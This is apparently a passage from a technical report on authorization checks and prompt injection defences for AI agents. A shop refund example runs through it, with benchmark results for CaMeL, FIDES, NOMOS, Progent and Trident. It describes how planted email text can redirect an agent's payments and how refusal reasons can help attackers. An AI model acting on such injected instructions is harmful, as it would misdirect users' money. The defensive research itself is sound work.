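### Narrow tools or a general shell

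The runtime could check Dana's refund because `refund_order` does only one thing. A shell, by contrast, is a text interface that can run almost any command on a computer, so the runtime has to work out what each line of text will do. At PocketOS, the line was an ordinary web request with a delete instruction inside it.

Coding agents need a shell for much of their work, so removing it is often impractical. A sandbox can restrict what the shell can access. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox may block a command to erase the disk, but can't check whether sending an email or transferring a file is part of the user's task. A developer can run the shell in a sandbox without credentials for live systems, and provide separate, narrow tools for actions such as deleting a database or paying a refund.

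### Checks at the tool or at the database

Developers can place a check at several points between the model and the data. Surapani and colleagues compare six:

| Position of the check | What it can use | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The tool name and arguments | The state of the order, and calls that take another route |
| In the runtime | The task and the earlier steps | Calls made outside that runtime |
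| Around one tool | The exact arguments | Hidden side effects of the tool |
| At a gateway in front of the service | The operation, the object and the token | The task behind the call |
| In the sandbox | Access to files, programs and the network | What the action means to the business |
| At the service or database | The record itself | Everyone except the holder of the credential |

A check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one near the data, which may not have the name of the person who made the request. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checking at several positions. In the shop, the runtime would check the worker's role and the order's price, and the payment service would separately confirm that the worker's account may issue refunds.

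Database permissions are often too coarse to control what an agent can do. Evil Martians' *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (2026) describes an assistant that had read-only access to a database but could still return peer review scores. The developers had to make its database access follow the application's permissions.

### Limits on totals and on time

A rule about single refunds permits any number of small ones. A faulty agent could refund a hundred $80 orders without once reaching $500. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the result of a rule depends only on the request and the information that comes with it, so the rule has no memory of earlier calls. The shop's runtime would have to keep a total and supply it with each request. If T is the amount already refunded today, a the new refund and B the daily limit, the condition is

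T + a ≤ B.

With a limit of $1,000, the agent could refund twelve $80 orders, for a total of $960. The engine would refuse a thirteenth refund because it would bring the total to $1,040.

The runtime also has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. Suppose T is $900 and two calls for $80 arrive together. If the runtime reads $900 for both calls before adding either refund, it calculates $980 for each and approves both, bringing the shop's total refunds to $1,060.

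Permission can also become invalid between the decision and the action. A supervisor might approve Dana's $620 refund just before the bank reverses the charge. Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, using a simulated excavator that takes instructions from a language model. The operator may approve a dumping site and then close it while the excavator is on its way.

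They ran 552 attack cases and 120 harmless ones through 14 versions of the control software. One version checked everything at approval, but when the movement started it checked only that the approval was genuine, unexpired and unused. It let through 120 unauthorised movements. The full method repeated the permission check when the movement started, let through no unauthorised movements, and accepted all 120 harmless cases. Another version also stopped every attack, but it required the machine to be in exactly the same position as at approval, so it rejected 24 harmless cases in which the machine had drifted four millimetres.

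A long action may need checks while it runs. When the operator closed the site during dumping, the excavator dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil there if the software had checked only at the start, and up to 0.33 if it kept checking. A refund takes almost no time, so for Dana one more check immediately before payment is enough. An agent processing several hundred refunds should repeat the check before each one.

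### What the model learns from a refusal

After a refusal, the runtime has to return something to the model, and the wording can affect what the model does next. Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* records the error from Amazon's service as "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", followed by a note that no policy determined the result. The message doesn't mention a price limit or a supervisor.

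In Dana's case, if the model correctly chooses order 4471 but is told only that the refund failed, it may try the other lamp order, which the policy engine will allow. It would be more useful to tell the model that this refund needs a supervisor, that the runtime has sent the request, and that the model should not refund a different order.

Precise reasons can also help an agent or an attacker get around a rule. If the refund tool accepted any amount, a model given the $500 limit could split a $620 refund into two of $310. The shop's tool prevents this by refunding only whole orders. A tool that accepted any amount would need to limit the total refunded per order.

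Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested attackers who could read the reasons for each refusal and adjust their next attempt. These attackers succeeded in every campaign against 12 of the 14 versions, but failed in all 5,120 attempts against the full method. The test covered only one simulated system, but the results suggest that a developer should first fix the gaps in the check, and can then explain refusals without revealing much that attackers can use.

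The runtime should also distinguish a refusal from a malfunction. Classmethod found that when Amazon's gateway lacks certain permissions of its own, it returns an internal server error and never evaluates the rules. A model that treats this error as a refusal might tell the worker that the shop forbids the refund, when the gateway actually needs repair.

### Gaps in current systems

Surapani and colleagues defined seven requirements for agent permissions and rated ten families of existing methods against each. Two authors rated the 70 combinations independently and initially disagreed on nine. A rating of "none" means the researchers found no such method, so unpublished systems may do better. Many of their sources were preprints.

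The methods were weakest at limiting combined information, where no family of methods earned more than a partial rating. An agent may have separate permission to read a calendar, a location history and an inbox, yet infer something from the three together that the user never agreed to reveal. A shop can limit refunds by keeping a running total in dollars, but no comparable unit exists for what an agent could infer.

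The review found several working research systems that enforce permissions at the moment of the call, but no standard that makes every call in every framework go through a check. Speed is part of the difficulty, because fully evaluating the task, the people involved and the origin of the data may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds per call. At 100 milliseconds each, checks on 200 calls would add 20 seconds to a job.

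Another gap is that a call usually carries the credential but not the user's task. In the review's example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and a second agent charges $847 to the user's card. A payment token can include a spending limit, but no standard token records that the charge must be for the cheapest flight. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a separate product from the policy service, did comparatively well in the review because every call passes through a permission check, but the record still attributes the call to the agent's account and doesn't name the person who made the request.

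Companies also have trouble working out who authorised an action. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The problem grows when agents from two companies work together, because neither company has the complete record and a permission cancelled at one may remain active at the other.

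The review also criticises most studies of these methods for reporting how many attacks a check stops but not how many legitimate actions it refuses. A policy engine that denied every refund would score perfectly on attacks stopped, but it would also refuse legitimate requests like Dana's.

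## Keeping outside text from changing the action

The permission check on Dana's refund depended on the model translating the worker's request. But an agent also reads emails, files and web pages written by other people, and the model receives them in the same stream of tokens as the request. If someone has planted instructions in an email, the model may translate those into its next tool call instead of the worker's request. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The resulting call can fit its schema, stay below $500 and carry the login of a worker who may issue refunds, so the checks described so far would let it through.

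*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that models have no formal way to separate instructions from data. A common defence is to screen incoming text with a second model that looks for attacks. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) considers this inadequate even at 99% accuracy, because attackers will search for the 1% that gets through. Several newer designs limit what outside text can influence instead of trying to recognise attacks.

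### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an early design of this kind. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads outside text. An ordinary program between them, called the controller, stores the outside text and the quarantined model's output under names such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model sees only these names, not the text they stand for.

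Suppose the card Dana paid with has expired, so she emails the shop a bank account number for her refund. The worker types "refund order 4471 to the account in Dana's latest email", and a supervisor has already approved the $620. The shop has added a tool called `pay_refund`, which takes an order number and an account number. The refund would go like this:

1. The privileged model asks for Dana's latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
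2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the account number in `$VAR1`. The controller stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model calls `pay_refund` with 4471 and `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the account number and makes the call.

Text planted in the email cannot add a refund for another order, because the model that makes the calls never reads the email. Willison allows one exception to this separation. The quarantined model may return a choice from a fixed list, such as a type of complaint, once ordinary code has confirmed that the choice is on the list.

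He called his proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and awkward to use. Two years later, he learned that it also had a flaw. Planted text can change what the quarantined model writes into `$VAR2`, even though it can't change which calls the agent makes. If the model writes an attacker's account number there, the controller sends $620 to the attacker.

### Labels that follow each value

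Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this flaw. As Willison explains, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, using only the user's request. A purpose-built interpreter then runs the program. For Dana, the plan could be:

```python
email = get_latest_email("Dana")
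account = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the bank account number", email)
pay_refund(order=4471, account=account)
```

The interpreter labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the label as recording the value's sources, or provenance, and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, a rule checks the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

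| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `4471` | The worker's request | Shop staff and Dana |
| `email` | A message from outside the shop | Shop staff and Dana |
| `account` | The same message, through the quarantined model | Shop staff and Dana |

The first two calls run because fetching an email changes nothing and the quarantined model has no tools. The source label on `account` stops the third call. A suitable rule for a payment tool, given by Nikolaou and colleagues, is that neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. The order number passes because the worker typed it. If the plan had taken the account number from the shop's own customer records, the payment would have passed too.

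The system can also ask the user about a call it has stopped. In Willison's email example, the agent sends directly to known addresses and can ask the user about an unknown one. If asked about the account, the worker could phone Dana on the number in the shop's records before approving it.

The readers part of the label stops a different kind of call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rule for FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft. If S is the set of people who may read a value and R is the set who would receive it, the call may run only if

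R ⊆ S.

When the agent combines two values, only people who may read both may read the result, so S = S₁ ∩ S₂. Suppose staff and Dana may read her order, while staff and the manufacturer may read a report on faulty lamps. Only staff may then read a summary that draws on both. The interpreter would stop a plan from emailing that summary to an attacker or to Dana.

FIDES hides a tool's result from the planning model only if the result is less trusted or more confidential than what the model has already read. It can also consider how much information a value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, whereas free text can carry new instructions, so a developer can write a rule that accepts a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but refuses free text from it.

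A single bit from the quarantined model can still cost the shop a lot of money. If the shop let the email determine which lamp broke, the model would choose between 4417 and 4471, and a dishonest customer could use that choice to turn an $80 refund into a $620 one.

### What the labels stop and what they cost

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Pairing each task with the attacker goals for its setting gives 629 security cases. The testers place the attack text where the agent will come across it, and a program then inspects the state of the simulated accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because text that misleads the agent might mislead the judge as well. They report three measures:

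- the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks,
- the share of attacked cases in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects,
- the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that reach their goal.

The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, states that the system "effectively solves" this benchmark. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that only two attacks succeeded in that evaluation. One was counted only because the scoring treated a word-for-word quotation from a hotel review as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a document.

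Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models, three times per task, and switched the label rules off and on. These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack:

| Model | Label rules off | Label rules on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

Among the runs that finished, no attack succeeded with the rules on, and only 5 of 622 runs had a successful attack with the rules off. Separating the planner from the reader therefore stopped nearly all attacks without the rules. Adding the rules stopped the rest but also eliminated almost half the useful work. The real risk without the rules is probably higher than 5 in 622, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. A real attacker would concentrate on cases like the other 47.

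Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 tasks, with the rules on and no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Their results break down like this:

| Setting | Tasks | Completed | Blocked by a rule | Allowed, but not what the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 7 | 5 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| **Total** | **97** | **49** | **26** | **22** |

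Three quite different models all reached 37.5% on the banking tasks, or six of 16. With so few tasks, the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the rules limit the result and that a better model would not raise it much. The GPT-5.2 agent lost 29 points and the MiMo-v2.5 agent lost 33, a difference due mainly to their different starting levels.

The rules blocked about half the tasks in banking and Slack, but only one of the 20 travel tasks. The share of tasks blocked at a shop would therefore depend on how often its workers' requests require the agent to take a recipient or an amount from text an outsider wrote. The table also counts every blocked call as a failure, though a deployed agent could ask the user to approve some of them.

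FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its rules were on. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under strict rules. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, it completed 16% more. FIDES let attacks through when its rules were off.

### A proof about information flow

Labels protect data only if the software tracks them, and Garby and colleagues found several places where CaMeL fails to do so. In one, a program sets a variable to true and changes it to false only if a customer's secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The next line can then send an email to an outsider or not, depending on that value.

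The code that restarts a plan after a failure can also leak secrets. Whether a rule blocked the last attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and because CaMeL doesn't track this code, repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.

Both leaks need an oddly constructed program, and an attacker who can't influence the plan would struggle to get one written. A third flaw seems more likely to affect ordinary plans. When a plan inserted an untrusted value into longer text, CaMeL treated the result as trusted.

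To rule out such gaps, Garby and colleagues defined LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every step of a program passes labels on. They then proved what an observer can learn from running any program in it. Take two runs that differ only in values the observer may not see, and let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that each run produces the visible outcome q. If both runs always finish, μ and ν are identical. Otherwise

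½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2,

where div is the probability that a run doesn't finish, for example because a rule stops it. If each run has a 4% chance of not finishing, the left-hand side is at most 0.04.

The theorem covers trust as well as secrecy. Replacing Dana's email with any other text would not change the probabilities of the values labelled as trusted, apart from the allowance for unfinished runs. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it applies to the same interpreter that calls the model. The proof assumes that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

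Applied strictly, these labels would block the request about Dana's bank account. LLMbda therefore has an `endorse` instruction that lets a plan declare an untrusted value trusted. The planning model writes this instruction before the agent has read anything from outside, and a reviewer can find every use of it in the plan. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value cannot leak secrets, but neither theorem shows that the endorsed value is correct.

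Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda, called Randori. It rehearses each plan in a simulated world until the plan runs without errors, and only then acts on the real one. This avoids a problem with retrying on real data, where an error message could carry outside text back to the planner. With its rules on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

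That is about twice CaMeL's completion rate under CaMeL's own rules, but the comparison isn't quite even because Randori enforces only some of those rules and its plans can endorse values that CaMeL would block. Without `endorse`, Randori's completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2%.

### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL discovers a forbidden payment only when the program reaches it, after earlier steps may already have changed something. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, examines the plan first. It turns the program into a finite set of states, one for each point in the plan, and records which arguments come from untrusted sources. A model checker, a program that explores every possible path through those states, then tests each rule. The payment rule looks like this:

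AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means that the value comes from an untrusted source or that its source isn't certain. If applied to `pay_refund`, the rule would reject the plan for Dana's refund before the agent opened her email. The checker also returns the path that breaks the rule, which here runs from the email to the account number to the payment. The software then prompts the planning model for a repaired plan, which might use the account in the shop's records.

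CaMeL's rules check one call at a time, while CaMeLoT's can also cover the order of calls and steps that must eventually happen. The shop could require that a supervisor approve any large payment before it is made, or that the agent close every refund case it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with seven unsafe plans for an agent on a company's security team. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. They chose these plans to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result doesn't indicate how often agents produce such plans.

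Some facts aren't available in advance, such as who has access to a shared file at the moment of sending. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules on trusted sources and leaves the rest to CaMeL at run time. It also treats uncertain values as untrusted, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

All of these systems work best when the planner can choose every step in advance. Costa and colleagues make this precise. Let D be the set of situations the agent might find, such as the possible contents of an inbox, and let T(d) be the set of call sequences that complete the task in situation d. The planner can choose the calls without reading anything if at least one sequence works in every situation:

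⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

Refunding order 4471 to the account in Dana's email meets this condition, because the plan can use a named placeholder for the account number, whatever the number turns out to be. The request "Deal with this morning's customer emails" doesn't meet it, because one customer may need a refund and the next a new lamp.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo hides this weakness, since only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, in online shopping, software projects and daily life. Each one also includes a helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Most of these results are for agents running GPT-4o:

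| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT, which makes a plan but lets a second check approve changes to it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Filters often misclassified the helpful instructions as attacks, and one of them, ProtectAI, reduced the GPT-4o agent's completion rate to zero.

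The zero for CaMeL is a worst case, since Li and colleagues included only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which ruled out one way of getting past a blocked step. The models in this comparison are old, and the researchers describe their attacks as weak against the latest models. Even so, the results make it hard to recommend a fixed plan for an agent that has to work through an inbox.

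The shop could split such work into two steps. An agent with no payment tool would read the morning's emails and list what each customer seems to want. The worker would then request each refund separately, and each request could have a fixed plan. This is less convenient, but the agent that handles money never takes instructions from an email.

### Wrong values and misread requests

A value can be wrong without containing any instruction. Both successful attacks on Randori involved a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file directed. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent did what the user asked but used false information. When Garby and colleagues removed `endorse`, the rules blocked the attack, but they would also have blocked the genuine file.

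Labels can't distinguish the genuine file from the forged one because they record where a value came from, and both files come from the same place. Dana's email has the same problem, since her real account number and an attacker's would carry identical labels. A trusted source can also be wrong. If Dana changed banks last year, the shop's records list her old account, and the payment rule would still allow a refund to it.

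Willison notes a related weakness in the design, which trusts whatever the user types. If the worker copies the account number from the email into the request, the system labels the number as coming from the worker.

Finally, the planning model can misread the request itself. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this happens even when all the data is trustworthy. In the Claude Haiku 4.5 test above, 22 of the 97 plans passed every rule but didn't do what the user wanted. If the worker types only "refund Dana for the broken lamp" and the plan refunds order 4417, no outside text has interfered, and nothing in the labels would make the rules block the refund.

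Hiding data from the planner may even make this mistake more likely. CaMeL's planner writes its program before the lookup runs, so the program may refund the first lamp in the list, as the Python script did in the comparison of formats.

Nikolaou and colleagues also tried to check plans against the request. A model extracts requirements from the user's words, and CaMeLoT tests the plan against them. A requirement might be that the plan must be able to reach a certain tool. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks. For Dana, the requirement would be that the plan calls `refund_order`, so a plan that refunds the wrong lamp would still meet it.

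## Writing the rules that the check applies

The policy engine in Dana's shop applies a rule written in Cedar, but the managers probably first wrote it as a sentence in the staff handbook: support workers may refund orders below $500, and larger refunds need a supervisor. Developers increasingly use a language model to turn such sentences into code. The model then translates both the worker's request into a tool call and the shop's policy into the rule that decides whether the call may run.

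A rule, like an action, can be valid without being faithful. AWS offers a tool that converts English sentences into Cedar. Given a sentence that allows refunds below $500, it produces a condition on the amount in the tool call. The condition is valid Cedar, and it is a reasonable reading because the sentence doesn't specify which amount to check. But the rule for Dana's shop has to use the price in the order database.

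AWS also lists wordings to avoid. Some leave out who has the permission ("Allow processing refunds under $500"), some depend on judgement ("when the amount is reasonable"), and some can be grouped in two ways ("A or B and C").

Real policies often concern the order of events too. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public software projects. In 90% of the projects, these files contained rules about sequence, such as running the tests before committing code. More than 40% contained nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for one purpose.

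### Where the rules come from

A model can write rules from a policy document, from the user's request, or from the request within limits that a fixed policy sets:

| Source of the rule | When the model writes it | What it could look like for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Once for each version of the document | Support workers may refund orders below $500 |
| The user's request | At the start of each task | This task may look up Dana's orders and make one refund |
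| The request, inside a fixed policy | At the start of each task | This task may refund one of Dana's orders, if it cost less than $500 |

A rule from the handbook changes rarely, so a developer has time to check it, but it permits much more than any single task needs. The $500 rule would let the agent refund another customer's $80 order while working on Dana's. A rule that a model derives from the request could prevent that, but it can't include the shop's limits if the model has seen only the request. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed base rules with rules that a model derives from each request and the user confirms before the first tool call.

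A compiled rule can also require an action instead of forbidding one. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026) describe a car assistant whose policy requires it to close any window that is more than 20% open when it switches on the air conditioning. A model compiles this policy once into a rule that names the triggering tool, the tool that reads the window positions, the threshold, and the call that closes a window. If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the software finds that two closing calls are missing and returns them to the agent. If it can't validate the arguments of such a call, it treats the rule as advice.

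The assistant succeeded in all three attempts on 53.3% of the 30 test tasks, compared with 50.0% for the baseline. It did worst on ambiguous requests. Code can check that the agent asked a question and received a yes, but not whether the agent should have asked. The checks also do nothing when no compiled rule covers the task.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) compiles a policy document into a checklist for each tool. A model applies the checklist, reading the whole conversation before every call that changes data, because the same call can be right after one conversation and wrong after another. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a version of this checker and found that test runs took 74% longer than with fixed rules. Task success was about the same for both, but the checker's was clearly lower when it used a smaller local model. Their own system records relevant facts from the conversation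 so that ordinary code can apply the rules.

### How NOMOS compiles a policy

NOMOS turns a policy document into rules in four passes, and only the second uses a model:

1. **PARSE** splits the document into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **EXTRACT** gives each clause to a model, which picks a condition from a fixed list and names the tools to block under that condition. It does this five times, and only rules that most of the runs produce survive a later vote.
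3. **RESOLVE** compares each candidate rule with the tool definitions, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. **MATERIALIZE** writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

One airline rule looks like this, with its labels simplified:

```
type:       forbidden
tool:       update_reservation_flights
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
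source:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified"
```

People still do part of the translation. For three kinds of customer service, they wrote 34 conditions, the code that evaluates each one, and tables showing which arguments each condition reads and which tools can change it. The model only connects clauses to these conditions and tools. This limits what the rules can express but makes them much easier to check.

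A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks it until its condition becomes true. If a fact is missing, the forbidden rule lets the call through and the precondition rule stops it, so NOMOS favors preconditions for approvals.

While the agent works, the facts come only from tool results and the user's own messages. If a planted email claims that the user has approved a transfer, the record doesn't change. Each approval covers only one attempt to change data, so an agent whose booking fails has to ask again before retrying.

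### Rules that could never work

The retail policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start, by email address or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, until the agent had authenticated the customer. No conversation could have got past its first step. The same mistake appeared in 4 of the 53 retail candidates. In Dana's shop, "look up the customer's orders before doing anything else" could become a rule that blocks `find_orders` until the agent has used it.

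RESOLVE can repair this without interpreting the policy. If T is the set of tools that a rule blocks and E is the set of tools that can lift the block, the repaired rule blocks only

T \ E,

meaning the tools in T that are not in E. If the condition depends on tools that don't exist in this setting, nothing could ever lift the block, and RESOLVE rejects the rule.

Yu and colleagues counted these faults:

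| Fault in the candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would lift the block | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| **Repaired or rejected** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |

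Most of the other candidates were duplicates from the five runs. In the end, NOMOS enforced 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

In a separate test with all the checks switched off, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could never work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could never work. A more capable model made some of the same mistakes. It wrote a rule that blocked all 14 airline tools until authentication, although the airline has no authentication tool.

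The check for rules that block their own remedy examines one rule at a time, so it misses deadlocks between two rules. If each rule blocks the tool that would satisfy the other, both pass the check, but the agent is still stuck.

### What the compiled rules changed

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench with an agent running a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because using the compiled rules would have biased the results in their favor.

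| | Airline, no rules | Airline, with rules | Retail, no rules | Retail, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share of those that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Task success per attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes, so some of the improvement came from doing less. Even so, it was clearly more likely to succeed at the same task two, three or four times in a row. In retail, the number of changes hardly fell, and the small drop in task success could be chance.

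The size of the improvement depends on how one requirement is read. Both policies require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes from the customer, but they don't specify whether one yes can cover two changes announced together. In the main figures, it covers only one. Under the looser reading, where it covers both, violations fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% in retail. Whoever owns the policy must decide which reading applies, since no check on the code can show which one they intended.

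Some clauses never became rules. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 airline sections and 8 of the 12 retail sections. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had missed, one of which covers where refund money may go. A missed clause produces no error message, so the developer may believe that the system enforces it.

### Rules written for each request

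*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's request instead. A model reads the request and the list of tools, then writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code blocks any call the rules don't allow.

The agent often discovers what a task needs only as it works, so a model can propose new rules after reading a tool's result. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

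A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing new. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, makes this comparison. Any update that would allow a new call needs approval, which was the case for 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests.

For Dana's refund, the first policy might allow `refund_order` with any order number, because the request contains none. After the lookup, the model might narrow this to the wrong order, 4417. The solver would accept the change without requiring approval, and the agent would then need approval to refund the lamp that broke.

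In Shi and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion approved automatically. Yu and colleagues ran its public version on the 16 banking tasks, using the same Gemma model for the agent and for writing the rules:

| System | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
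| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Nine of the 16 attacks that succeeded against Progent involved the request "pay the bill, like last month". The request doesn't identify an account, so a rule based on it alone has to either block the payment or allow payment to any account, including an attacker's.

The NOMOS rule came from a policy that allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. That history should include whoever received last month's payment, and it doesn't include the attacker. The policy required the software to check the bank's records, which contained the missing information.

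This rule can block legitimate payments. In another task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, and the account number appears only in that file. NOMOS blocks both the attacker's payment and the real one. The rule also allows payments to anyone already in the transaction history, and in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an injected payment to such a recipient.

The comparison also has limits. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it once after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. With only 16 tasks, the difference between 62.5% and 70.8% could be due to chance.

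On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a similar policy stopped every attack but reduced ordinary task success from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often require the agent to open a link or write to a channel it has just read about, but the rule allows only targets that the user named.

### A fixed policy around each task

*Trident* (2026) combines a fixed policy with narrower rules for each task. An administrator writes a root policy that applies to every task. From the user's request, a model then writes a task ceiling, which is the most that this task may need, and a task policy, which covers what the agent may do at the moment. Before the agent reads any outside data, a solver checks that

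A(task policy) ⊆ A(task ceiling) ⊆ A(root policy).

The paper's example is a request to deal with a caterer's email and pay from the team account. The user doesn't name the caterer or the amount, so a rule written in advance can't include them. Trident uses a template with a blank:

permit one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, if θ comes from a vendor record.

When the agent looks up the caterer in the company's vendor records, ordinary code fills in θ. The email can influence which of the three vendors on file gets paid, but it can't supply a new account number. It can still inflate the invoice, so the template caps the amount.

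The model that writes these policies never reads tool results or the agent's requests for more permission, whereas Progent's rule writer reads tool results, so planted text can influence its rules. *Trident* tested both systems on 45 new tasks, nearly all of which require the agent to make some decisions based on content it reads. When every approval request was granted, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks succeeded against Progent, depending on the model, and at most 4.8% succeeded against Trident. When simulated users rejected every request that showed the attacker's target, 5.8% to 11.9% of attacks still succeeded against Progent and none succeeded against Trident.

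With GPT-4.1, Trident completed 54.2% of tasks under attack and Progent completed 35.4%, but Trident cost 3.8 times as much to run. Replacing Trident's hand-written root policy with a generic one reduced its completion rate only slightly, to 52.5%.

In Dana's shop, the root policy would contain the $500 limit, and the task ceiling would allow one refund. A template could require the order number to come from a lookup of Dana's orders. This would protect other customers' orders, but both lamps would fit the template.

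### A graph of what the agent may do

FAVA checks how permissions and data relate across several steps. A model first extracts the user's intent, the protected data, the proposed actions, any prerequisites and the destinations, along with the text that supports each one. Ordinary code then turns these into a permission graph. Its nodes include data sources, tool calls and destinations, and its edges show how data flows and which steps depend on others. Labels such as "secret" spread along the edges.

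A solver then checks each action against the policy. Let H[v, secret] mean that secret data has reached step v, and let A[v, c] mean that step v has permission c. A ban on sending secrets over the network becomes

¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, send]) for every step v.

A rule against committing untested code becomes

A[v, commit] ⇒ Seen(tests passed, v),

so the agent may commit only if an earlier step recorded that the tests passed.

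Zhang and colleagues report that FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. That average hides a large difference between types of case:

| Type of case | Forbidden actions blocked | Harmless actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks described mainly in ordinary language | 497 of 504 | 3 of 72 |
| Cases with structured or labelled evidence | 134 of 134 | 91 of 91 |

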